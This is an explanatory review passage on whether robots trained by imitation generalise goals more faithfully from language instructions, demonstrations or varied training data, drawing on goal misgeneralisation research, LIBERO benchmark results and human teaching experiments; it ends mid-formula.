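# Do language instructions make robots generalise goals more faithfully than demonstrations do?

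## What it means for a robot to learn the right goal

Imitation learning trains robots from recordings of a task, called demonstrations. To make a demonstration, a person steers a robot arm through the task, often by remote control, while a computer logs the camera images and the arm's movements. A learning algorithm then uses many demonstrations to fit a policy, the function that turns what the robot observes into actions, until the policy's actions match the recorded ones. The method suits skills that are hard to write down as rules, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

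A robot trained this way can move competently in a new situation and still do the wrong task. For example, a robot might be trained in a kitchen with a bowl, a plate and a cabinet, where every demonstration ends with the bowl on the plate. Its demonstrations in other kitchens include opening drawers and putting things in them. When someone asks it to put the bowl in the cabinet's top drawer, it picks up the bowl and sets it neatly on the plate. Roboticists disagree about whether robots make this mistake less often when they are told the goal in words than when they are shown it, and about whether the choice matters much.

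### Imitation and its goal signals

The commonest form of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, treats the problem as prediction. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, a paper on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, write the training objective in a form general enough to cover most robots that learn this way. Without its time indices it reads

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, C)\right]$$

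where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training demonstrations, $o$ is what the robot has recently observed (camera images and joint positions), $a$ is the short run of actions that came next in the recording, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The remaining symbol, $C$, is the context: anything else the policy receives about the task. Training changes $\theta$ so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible, and the loss is the same quantity with its sign flipped. Practical systems often substitute something easier to compute. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, minimise the average gap between predicted and recorded movements.

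The person's goal enters the formula only through $C$, and only to the extent that $C$ helps predict the recorded actions. The formula also does not cover situations outside $\mathcal{D}$. A slightly misaligned grasp can leave the robot with a view that appears in no training demonstration. *Physical AI* points out that a low imitation error therefore does not guarantee that the robot will finish the task.

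Robots differ in what goes into $C$. For some policies $C$ is empty, and they learn from training demonstrations with no goal input. In the example kitchen, such a policy would put the bowl on the plate whenever someone switched it on. This works for a robot with one job, but not when the same scene allows several. A picking robot facing a full bin, for example, needs to know which object to pick. In *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020) objected that imitation from motion alone gives the teacher no way to say what the motion was for. Earlier engineers had specified the goal with hand-made codes, such as a string of numbers with a one in the position of the target object.

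Other policies receive the goal as a demonstration or a picture. A demonstration-conditioned policy takes a demonstration of the wanted task as a prompt when it is used, in addition to the demonstrations it was trained on. A goal-image policy takes a picture of the result, such as the bowl in the open drawer. Training pictures take almost no extra work to obtain, because a later frame of a training demonstration shows where the recorded actions led. Ai and colleagues take some goal images from the final frame of each recorded segment and others from up to four seconds ahead.

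A language-conditioned policy is trained on demonstrations paired with written descriptions, and in use it takes a new instruction from a person. Stepputtis and colleagues built an early example, a simulated arm that picked up a cup and poured from it. It completed 84% of these two-step tasks when a program wrote the instructions, and 64% when people phrased them freely.

All of these policies usually learn from demonstrations. A robot that follows instructions learned what "put" and "drawer" mean for its own arm by imitating recordings with those words attached, so "language versus demonstrations" is a slightly misleading name for the dispute. The real comparison is between goal signals added to imitation. (Some recent models mix in other data. The training set for π0.7 includes failed attempts, recordings of earlier models at work and videos of people, though demonstrations remain a large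 part of it.)

### Vision-language-action models

Most language-conditioned robots in recent experiments use vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To build one, engineers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text to connect words with pictures. They add a part that outputs movements and continue the training on robot demonstrations with written labels. They hope the robot will keep what the network had already learned, so that it can recognise a drawer that wasn't in any demonstration.

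The model π0 (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) feeds two or three camera images and the instruction into PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The robot's joint angles go into a separate network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert. The action expert uses the joint angles and what PaliGemma has computed from the images and words to refine random noise, in ten steps, into the next 50 actions. These make up one second of movement at the model's top speed. This technique, called flow matching, lets the model represent several good ways of doing the same thing without averaging them into a bad one.

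Its successor π0.5 adds a written intermediate step, so that "clean the kitchen" becomes "open the fridge door" before the arm moves. π0.7, from April 2026, can also take in pictures of how the scene should look moments later, and notes on the speed and quality of the recorded attempt. During use, a separate image generator makes those pictures from the instruction, so the robot is both told and shown what to do.

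Kim and colleagues made OpenVLA-OFT by modifying OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about a million robot recordings, to produce a whole sequence of actions in one pass. OFT stands for "optimized fine-tuning", where fine-tuning means further training on a small set of demonstrations of a specific task. NVIDIA's GR00T models are for humanoid robots. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a version with 2.2 billion parameters, 1.34 billion of them in the vision-language part.

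### Goal misgeneralisation, from a video game to a kitchen

The kitchen mistake is called goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known one uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, against a wall. Langosco and colleagues then tested the trained agent out of distribution, meaning on levels that differed from the training data in a way that mattered. In these levels, they placed the coin at random. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it generally ignored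 the coin and went to the right-hand end.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent earns little of the intended reward in a new setting because it keeps acting capably while appearing to optimise some other reward. The formal definition compares two explanations of the recorded behaviour, that the agent is pursuing some reward or that it is a mechanism with no objective. If the first fits better and the intended reward is still low, the goal has misgeneralised. An agent that gets stuck or dies has failed in capability instead. Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to produce real skill, and a stand-in for the goal that matches the true goal throughout training but differs from it later. In the paper's coin-collecting game, the stand-in was "go right", and placing the coin at random in just 2% of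 the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Imitation has no reward, so the definition has to be adapted before it applies to the kitchen example. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) do most of this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which extends the definition to any learning system. In their version, a system misgeneralises when it is capable of the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal that was also consistent with training. In one case that involves no reward, they gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before answering. When the next problem was 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It had picked up "ask something first" from the examples, much as an imitating robot can pick up an unintended goal from demonstrations.

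For robots, the person's intention has to replace the reward as the standard of success. In a simulator, this intention becomes a condition that a program can check, such as "the bowl is in the top drawer". The condition is used only for grading, and the policy never receives it. "Correct training" means that the demonstrations did what their labels describe and that the policy reproduces them in familiar scenes. "Goal" describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues explicitly do not require the system to have an inner representation of a goal or a desire to reach it.

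A failure is goal misgeneralisation only if the robot was capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it good at the task. The example includes drawers in other kitchens because a robot that had never handled a drawer, and so did the only thing it could do with a bowl, would not be a case of goal misgeneralisation. A practical check is to take the plate away. If the robot then puts the bowl in the drawer, it already had the skill.

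### Telling the errors apart

A specification error is a fault in the goal signal. If the person says only "put the bowl away", they could reasonably mean the bottom drawer or a shelf. A goal image can also be unclear, since a photograph of the finished kitchen with the drawer shut doesn't show the bowl. In both cases, even a perfect policy could do the wrong thing.

Whether a failure is a specification error or goal misgeneralisation depends on what counts as the goal signal. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent still followed it, despite penalties that it could observe. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation because the goal signal was the reward, which was correct.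 For a demonstration-conditioned robot, the goal signal is the demonstration given as a prompt. If the robot followed a misleading demonstration, its behaviour would be very similar, but the failure would be a specification error.

In an execution failure, the arm might open the top drawer and lift the bowl, but drop it on the way. These failures are common enough to obscure other kinds. *From Intention to Execution* (2025), which tested VLAs on 50 tasks, reports a wide gap between how well the models identify what to do in unfamiliar conditions and how reliably they do it.

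| What happens in the kitchen | Task done? | Touches the bowl? | Touches the top drawer? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot sets the bowl on the plate | No | Yes | No | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Robot opens the top drawer, then drops the bowl | No | Yes | Yes | Execution failure |
| Told only to "put the bowl away", robot uses the bottom drawer | No | Yes | No | Specification error |

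The success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, is zero in every row, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It can also make an agent seem to have learned the right goal when it may not have. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), retrained the standard agent and found that it collected the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only better avoidance of lava and monsters.

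Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, report a grounding rate as well as a success rate. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction, whether or not it finishes the task. In one of their test sets, the model π0 had a grounding rate of 70.9% and a success rate of 34.4%, so in more than a third of trials it reached the right object but then failed the task. The success rate alone would not distinguish those trials from ones in which it never touched the object.

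Touching the right object doesn't always show that the robot has the right goal. In the kitchen, the robot touches the bowl whether it is heading for the plate or the drawer, so one also has to log contact with the drawer or the bowl's final position. Fang and colleagues also count how often the robot performs the old training task instead of the new one, which would detect the bowl being put on the plate. In the same π0 test, the gripper touched the old task's object in 37.1% of trials, and since the two shares add up to more than 100%, it must have touched both objects in some trials. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, avoid this overlap by logging where the gripper first closes. After they moved the target objects, π0.5 closed on the right one in 42 of 200 trials. The count fell to 29 when they excluded trials where the object stood in a place that a different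 training task had always sent the arm, since habit could explain those hits.

Even a clean record of where the bowl went doesn't show why the policy put it there. The policy might infer the task from the look of the kitchen and give the instruction little or no weight, which is called a vision shortcut. Or it might use the instruction only to select a familiar movement, without working out what the current scene requires. This is called instruction-action binding. For example, if the plate has been moved and the robot is asked to put the bowl on it, the arm sets the bowl down where the plate used to be. Distinguishing between the two requires counterfactual tests, in which the experimenter changes the instruction or the scene so that a different action becomes correct.

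### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from LIBERO, a simulated set of 130 household tasks for a robot arm that Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). Each task has an instruction and 50 training demonstrations, which people recorded by operating the arm remotely. One scene closely resembles the example kitchen, with the bowl between a plate and a cabinet. In that scene, the simulator registers success when the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it.

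VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks. In Spatial, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the scene contains two identical bowls in different positions. In Object, each task has a different object to pick up and place. Long contains tasks with several steps. Goal is the only suite whose ten tasks all share a single scene, with the same objects in the same arrangement, so the robot can distinguish the tasks only by the instruction.

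OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% across the four suites, but a high score doesn't by itself show that a model follows instructions well. Fang and colleagues tested this by deleting the instructions. The table gives their success rates in per cent, first with the instruction and then without it.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
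| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |

Outside Goal, a robot can largely infer the task from the scene, and OpenVLA-OFT does almost as well without instructions. In Goal it drops to 10%, the score a robot would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. The π0 row is harder to interpret because an empty instruction is itself out of distribution. Its steep falls could mean that π0 relies on the words or merely that it performs badly when they are missing. High scores with instructions do not show whether a policy uses their meaning, either. Liu and colleagues, working with smaller networks than today's VLAs, found that full task descriptions helped no more than arbitrary task labels.

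### Where the views part

One view is that language states a goal best, because an instruction can name the drawer and leave out everything incidental. Another is that a picture or a demonstration given as a prompt works better, because it specifies details that "open the fridge door" leaves out, such as how to grip the handle. A third is that the form of the request hardly matters if every training demonstration in a kitchen ends with the bowl on the plate, and that the remedy is more varied training data. With tasks and training data held equal, the first two views predict that one goal signal will beat the others, while the third predicts that none will. Another test is to give an instruction that conflicts with what the robot learned to do in a familiar scene. If the robot follows the instruction, it may be acting on what the words mean or replaying a movement that went with them in training.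 Language may also cause failures that a picture would avoid. Whether the remedies that work change the language input or the training data bears most directly on the third view.

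## The case for telling a robot its goal and the case for showing it

People who favour instructions point out that the same demonstrations usually fit several goals and contain cues that accompany the right action without being the reason for it. A policy that relies on such a cue can match its training demonstrations almost perfectly, then go wrong as soon as the cue no longer accompanies the right action.

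### Causal confusion

The standard account of this problem is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, which illustrates it with a car. Two neural networks learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Braking lasts for a while, so the light is on in most of the frames where the driver is braking, and the first network can predict the driver's actions well by braking whenever the light is on. This rule fails when the network itself is driving, because the light stays off until the network brakes. The second network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well, although it has less information.

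De Haan and colleagues describe what the car observes at time $t$ as a list of factors, $X^t_1, \dots, X^t_n$. Some of them cause the expert's action, $A^t$. The rest are nuisance variables, which correlate with the action only because earlier observations and actions influenced both. Behaviour cloning estimates $p(A^t \mid X^t)$, the probability of each action given the recorded factors, and a nuisance variable can be as useful for this as a cause. A policy that chooses its own actions needs $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, the probability of each action if someone set the factors by hand. For example, switching on the brake light by hand would not make a human driver brake. With $n$ factors there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, and it is often impossible to tell which is right from recordings alone.

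To produce this effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. In Pong, a policy given this number predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings more accurately than a policy without it, but it played worse. The researchers also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one without it, but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

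In the example kitchen, the look of the room is like the brake light. It predicts "bowl on the plate" in every training demonstration, so a robot that relies on it will still put the bowl on the plate when someone wants it in the drawer. Causal confusion can cause goal misgeneralisation, but it can also cause plain failures of skill. A car that never brakes, for example, isn't competently pursuing any goal.

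The 2019 remedy was to train one network that could act on any of the $2^n$ assumptions about which of $n$ factors matter, then choose among those assumptions. The researchers either asked the expert what to do where the assumptions disagreed, or let the policies act and measured their reward. Both methods add information that the recordings lack, but they take considerable extra work. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) also objected that the evidence for them came from simplified environments in which the researchers had planted the misleading cue.

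### What an instruction can add

An instruction seems to be an easier way to supply the information missing from a demonstration. A single demonstration of the bowl going into the top drawer is consistent with "put the bowl in the top drawer", "put the bowl in whichever drawer is open" and "clear away whatever is next to the plate". A short sentence rules out all but one of these goals. It can also state conditions, such as "unless the bowl is chipped", that would take a series of contrasting demonstrations to show.

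This works only if the robot knows what the words mean, and VLAs learn this largely from pretraining on images and text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces this approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Pretraining lets a robot interpret an instruction using knowledge that would be very expensive to collect with robot arms. Demonstrations can also benefit from pretraining, since engineers can build a demonstration-conditioned policy on a network pretrained on video.

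Recent work with general-purpose language models makes the case for telling a robot its goal look stronger. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the results were astonishingly good after five iterations. Astra also had a reference image, so it was not relying on the instruction alone. But *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which a single demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model controlled the robot directly. This suggests that demonstrations may help these systems less than they help policies trained by imitation.

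One obvious objection to the argument from causal confusion is that the instruction is just another input, and the imitation objective doesn't force a policy to use it when the scene already predicts the action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) includes, among the known cases of causal confusion, VLAs that barely react when someone changes the wording of the instruction. One explanation it cites is that a few words have little influence beside a dense stream of images. The paper adds that researchers have so far needed either a separate fix for each case or a general but laborious one, asking the expert for corrections while the robot runs. An earlier paper instead attributed the failures to covariate shift, in which a policy's own small errors carry it into situations that the expert never visited. If that is right, naming the relevant feature would help less,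 because the policy would be failing in unfamiliar situations rather than following the wrong cue.

### What an instruction leaves out

Advocates of showing a robot its goal argue that a sentence leaves much of the task unspecified. The roboticist Chris Paxton gives the example of "Put away the groceries", which doesn't specify where the milk goes, which way the labels face or that the jars should stand together on one side of the fridge. In *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, Paxton (2026) concludes that people should prompt robots with video, and compares this to learning to repair a dryer from YouTube rather than Wikipedia. In this argument, the ideal goal signal would be one demonstration of the task on the same hardware in a new setting, because it shows what the robot should do at every instant.

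Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches*, offer a more systematic version. They classify goal signals by whether they specify too little (under-specification) or too much (over-specification), and by whether they describe only the end state or the whole course of the action. "Pick can" is under-specified on the end state, since the robot could finish with the can in many positions. A goal image is over-specified on the end state because it fixes every pixel, including irrelevant background. A full video is over-specified along the whole course. They propose RT-Trajectory, which uses a rough sketch of the gripper's path drawn over the camera image, with circles where it should grasp and release. The table applies the scheme to the bowl and the drawer.

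| Goal signal | What it leaves open | What it fixes needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: "put the bowl in the top drawer" | Where in the drawer, which grip, which path | Almost nothing |
| Photograph of the bowl in the open drawer | Which grip, which path | The plate's position, the lighting |
| Video of someone doing it | Almost nothing | The speed, the exact path, the person's hand |
| Sketch of the gripper's path | The finer details of the movement | The rough path |

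Under-specification in an instruction is a specification error only when the person cares about the detail left out. If the person doesn't care where in the drawer the bowl ends up, an instruction that leaves this open is better than a picture that fixes it. The extra detail in a picture does harm only if the policy treats it as part of the goal.

Gu's group also argues that the form of the goal signal affects how closely a new task's input resembles a policy's training data. Folding a towel, for example, requires an arm movement much like picking something up and placing it elsewhere. A sketch for folding is therefore close to the training data of a policy trained on sketches of pick-and-place paths, whereas an instruction to fold contains an unfamiliar verb for a policy trained on the words "pick" and "place". In the group's tests on unseen skills, policies given sketches did better than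 those given instructions or goal images.

Jain, Attarian and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *Vid2Robot*, a paper on a policy that takes a video of a person or a robot as its prompt. They point out that "open" calls for very different movements with a drawer, a cabinet and a jar with a screw cap. A robot should carry over what it learned from one drawer to another, but not from a drawer to a jar. A goal image may not show which motion is wanted, since "hold the flag" and "wave the flag" can end in the same picture. Some tasks, such as kneading dough or knitting, are hard to convey in either text or still images.

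These examples mix two kinds of missing information. Where the milk goes is part of the goal, so a robot that puts it on the wrong shelf has done the wrong thing. "Open the jar" states the goal but leaves out the twisting motion, and a robot that doesn't know the motion is more likely to fail at the right task than to succeed at a wrong one. Much of the case for showing is about this kind of skill, so it could be correct without settling whether demonstrations reduce goal misgeneralisation.

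Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that video-conditioned policies had until then performed worse than language-conditioned ones, although theirs improved on an earlier video-conditioned system. Their training also relied on language. It required pairs of videos showing the same task, which they matched using the tasks' written instructions. They also trained the network to give a video and its description similar internal representations. The policy therefore learned partly from language which differences between two videos matter.

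### Robots prompted with one demonstration

By 2026 the argument for showing rested on more than examples. In August the robotics company Generalist AI announced GEN-1.5, a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration, given as a prompt, with no further training. The demonstration contains sensor data and the accompanying movements, recorded with a pair of handheld grippers or on the robot itself. It takes up part of the model's 30-second memory, and the rest holds what the robot has just observed. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten tasks, including working zippers, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, with demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds. Ten steps of further training on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%.

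The company says it prefers demonstrations because many physical actions are hard to describe. It gives the example of pressing two Lego bricks together, which is far easier to show than to describe. It also found that the robot could combine prompts. Given one recording of a pencil pouch being unzipped and another of money being taken out, the robot did both in turn and filled in the movements between them, which neither recording contained.

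Generalist AI describes the tasks as simple and short, the success rates as modest and the prompted skills as more brittle than those learned through further training. An average success rate also doesn't distinguish attempts at the wrong goal from failed attempts at the right one. Even a success may not come from the demonstration, since a robot facing a closed jar may twist the lid in response to the jar itself. Some versions of the model that had learned only to put one block in one bowl also sorted blocks by colour or category. The company presents this as a sign of physical common sense, but sorting would be the wrong goal if someone wanted only one block moved.

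Skild AI, another robotics company, made a broader claim the same month for its model S1, which takes its task from a video. *Introducing S1* concedes that words are usually enough for a simple action such as "hand me the mug", but argues that delicate or long tasks need to be shown. To test this, the company trained video-prompted and language-prompted policies with the same data, the same computing budget and, apart from the prompt, the same architecture. On familiar tasks with 1,000 hours of training data, the language-prompted policy succeeded on 53% of steps and the video-prompted one on 43%, but the order reversed as the data grew. On unfamiliar tasks with 100,000 hours, the video-prompted policy scored 66% and the language-prompted one 9%.

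That is a very large gap, but it doesn't measure goal errors specifically. One of the unfamiliar skills was flipping a pancake, and a robot that has never done this can understand the request but not know the movement, which the video shows. The benchmark was the company's own, and people stepped in after failures so that later steps could still count. The result also depends heavily on how detailed the instructions were, since someone could describe a ten-minute task step by step. Some individual cases that Skild AI describes are better evidence about goals. When the video showed a watering can and the robot had only a cup of water, it watered the plant from the cup. When the demonstrator dropped an egg and made a mess, the robot performed the step in a controlled way. In both cases, the robot seems to have worked out what the demonstration was for. But these are selected examples, with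 no count of how often the robot copied the wrong thing.

It isn't clear how a model comes to read demonstrations in this way. Paxton says the ability doesn't seem to arise naturally in robot models, as it does in language models, and that engineers often have to train for it. Skild AI trained for it by giving the model its training tasks only through demonstrations. Generalist AI says that it did not train for the ability, and that it emerged from eight months of general training on physical activity.

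### Which parts of a demonstration count

The counterargument is that a demonstration never shows which of its details matter. In a cluttered scene, the same actions can be consistent with different objectives (*ICLR*, 2026). Li, Han and colleagues (2026) call this prompt ambiguity in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*. Suppose someone wearing a glove quickly picks up a mug by its handle from the left of the table. The robot might be meant to pick up that mug wherever it is, to pick up whatever is on the left, or to hold mugs by their handles.

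They decided in advance that the robot should follow the type of action, the identity of the object, the order of the steps and the part of the object that the hand grips. It should ignore moderate changes in the object's position, the demonstrator's speed, hand and habits, and the lighting, background and clutter. To teach this, they paired each robot recording with human videos in which the objects were in different places or the scene looked different.

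They also trained a version without the varied pairing, so that each human video closely matched the robot's own scene. When the objects were where the video showed them, the two versions performed about equally well, at 81% and 80%. When the experimenters moved the target, the version trained with varied pairing still succeeded in 79% of trials, but the version without it succeeded in only 51% and tended to reach for where the object had been in the video. This is causal confusion again, now in the goal signal. The object and its position had always gone together in that version's training, so nothing in the training favoured following the object over following the position.

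A second comparison bears on the claim that demonstrations are good at showing how a task should be done. Li and colleagues left out training data in which people handled the same object in different ways, and counted how often the robot followed the intention shown in the video. This made almost no difference for the order of steps, where the averages were 96% and 94%. For the choice of grip, such as holding a cup by its handle or its body, the rate fell from 82% to 49%. Instructions tend to omit how to hold an object, and the robot learned to read this from a video only when its training data included different ways of handling the same object.

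Deciding in advance what a robot should ignore also has limits. Li and colleagues treat the demonstrator's speed as noise, but admit that some users would want the robot to match it. A policy trained to ignore speed will ignore it for those users too. Users can settle the question at the time with an instruction such as "as slowly as I did", provided the policy can interpret it.

### Experiments on teaching

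Instructions also rely on an unstated assumption that both sides connect the words to the same things. In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) tested how much this matters when people teach each other. They built an online game in which a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot character and collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The learner could see the colours and shapes but not the values. A teacher, who could see the values, watched and then either sent written messages or played the same level while the learner looked on. Each pair played ten rounds. In half the conditions the teacher could also see the colours and shapes, and in the other half the teacher saw only the objects' positions and values.

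The results come from 164 pairs and 111 people who played alone. The table gives the pairs' mean final scores.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher sees colours and shapes | Teacher sees only positions and values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the values also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who could not see the learner's view did not help on average. These teachers resorted to remarks such as "top left corner is the best", which did not help in the next round because the objects had moved. Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the learner's view. Most teachers demonstrated by playing as well as they could, which did not require knowing what the learner saw.

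When teacher and learner shared a view, the two methods produced almost the same scores, but learners formed different ideas of what was valuable. Sumers and colleagues used each learner's choices to estimate how much value they attached to each feature. Learners who had watched demonstrations valued circles in general. Only those who had received messages from a teacher with the same view gave proper weight to the best combination, a circle of one particular colour. Language was more precise in this sense. Someone who watches a teacher collect a pink circle can't tell whether the colour, the shape or both made it attractive.

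Three years later, in a second paper, *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) varied the difficulty of the rule. Objects now differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow, and the rules ranged from "blue is good" to combinations of all three features. Among 208 pairs, learners taught in words learned the rule better, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners taught by demonstration tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. That error resembles goal misgeneralisation, since the simpler rule fits much of what the learner saw but fails elsewhere. A second experiment with 284 pairs hid the features from some of the teachers. This made teaching by words much less effective but had little effect on teaching by demonstration, as in 2020.

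People who play such a game already share a language, which may give words an unfair advantage. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by using neural networks that had to develop their own code. They trained a teacher network and a student network together. The teacher received the value of every colour and shape, and the student had to choose the best of three objects. The teacher could send either two examples of correct choices or a message of up to ten symbols, which meant nothing at first.

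With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better on combinations of values that were not in the training data. With four or more of each, messages worked better, and the gap widened as the task grew. Messages also held up better when the teacher had learned from little data. In the most extreme case, with only 5% of the possible combinations used in training, students taught by demonstration did no better than chance, while those taught by messages scored well above it. In one such run, the teacher used just two different messages, which must have conveyed something general, like "red and blue are good", because two messages can't list the values in hundreds of cases.

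### From teaching games to robots

The human studies isolate the goal more cleanly than most robot experiments because steering a character towards a shape takes hardly any skill. For the same reason, they don't test the argument for showing a robot how to grip and move. Their demonstrations were also unusually easy to follow, because the teacher steered the same character through the same level as the learner, whereas a robot often has to learn from a human hand in another room. A GEN-1.5 prompt recorded on the robot itself is closer to the game. Learners also saw their score after every round and could correct a wrong idea, which a robot with one instruction and no feedback cannot do.

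Shared reference also fails differently in robots. In the game, the learner understood "pink circle", but the teacher lacked the information to say it. With a robot, the person can usually see and name the top drawer, but the policy may not connect those words to the right part of the image and the right movement. Either gap makes an instruction useless, so the general finding probably carries over to robots, but the size of the effect doesn't. The network study is even less comparable to robotics, because its messages were in a code that teacher and student had developed for a single game, while a robot has to follow ordinary English that it learned from captions and labelled recordings.

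If complexity affects robots as it affects people, language should help most when the goal is a rule with several conditions. "Put the bowl in the top drawer" is closer to the easy rules in the 2023 study, which both methods taught successfully. Tests made up of such tasks may therefore miss the main advantage of language.

Sumers and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a teacher might do best to start with demonstrations and then give specific corrections in words. *JEDI* (2026) tested a related combination, a policy prompted with both an instruction and demonstrations, on simulated tasks where the order of the objects matters. When the instruction didn't mention the order, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of trials. When the instruction gave the opposite order to the demonstrations, the robot completed the instructed order in 78.8%. A real robot given an instruction and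 eight demonstrations that conflicted with it followed the instruction in eight of ten trials.

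## The case that training data matters more than the form of the goal

The third view starts from the fact that imitation encourages a policy to use a goal signal only where it helps predict the recorded actions. In the example kitchen, if every training demonstration comes with the words "put the bowl on the plate", the policy can predict the actions just as well from the look of the room, and recording another thousand such demonstrations would not help. *PerturBot* (2026), a paper on training VLAs with altered data, argues more generally that more demonstrations of the same kind keep such cues predictive. On this view, people who want a robot to pursue the right goal should worry much more about which tasks and scenes they record together than about whether they state the goal in words or pictures.

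### How much an instruction can add

Information theory makes this precise. Entropy, written $H$ and measured in bits, is the average uncertainty about something: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a coin that always lands heads. Let $s$ stand for the scene, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the recorded action. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, start with $H(\ell \mid s)$, the uncertainty about the instruction that remains for someone who has seen the scene. Seeing the action as well reduces this to $H(\ell \mid s, a)$. The size of the reduction is the conditional mutual information, $I(\ell; a \mid s)$, which measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other beyond what the scene reveals. Uncertainty about which instruction someone gave can't fall below zero, so

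$$I(\ell; a \mid s) = H(\ell \mid s) - H(\ell \mid s, a) \le H(\ell \mid s)$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity equals $H(a \mid s) - H(a \mid s, \ell)$, the amount by which knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action. This reduction can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene. If the instruction can always be guessed from the scene, a policy gains nothing by reading it.

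Suppose that 99% of the demonstrations in a kitchen carry the instruction "put the bowl on the plate" and the rest "put the bowl in the drawer". The instruction then has very little left to explain:

$$H(\ell \mid s) = -0.99\log_2 0.99 - 0.01\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

If the demonstrations are instead divided equally among ten tasks, the figure is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, about forty times as much. LIBERO's Goal suite is like the second kitchen, and its other suites are close to the first. Lian's group trained a model on LIBERO with the instructions hidden throughout, so the missing instructions were not out of distribution, as they would be for a model trained with them. The model succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials in the other three suites and in 9.8% in Goal.

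*RoboFollow* (2026) uses the same quantity to design a benchmark. Its 75 training tasks share only six starting scenes, so with equal numbers of demonstrations per task, the scene leaves at least 3.6 bits of uncertainty about the task. The calculation counts tasks and ignores differences in wording, which matters because the bound is only an upper limit. Ten paraphrases of "put the bowl on the plate" would raise the entropy of the instruction without making it any more useful to a policy.

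Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, turn the bound into a statement about training loss. They measure the loss as the negative log-probability of the recorded actions. The lowest average loss a policy can reach is then $H(a \mid s, \ell)$ if it uses the instruction, which they call $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VLA}}$, and $H(a \mid s)$ if it uses vision alone, which they call $\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}$. If $H(\ell \mid s)$ is no more than some small number $\varepsilon$, then

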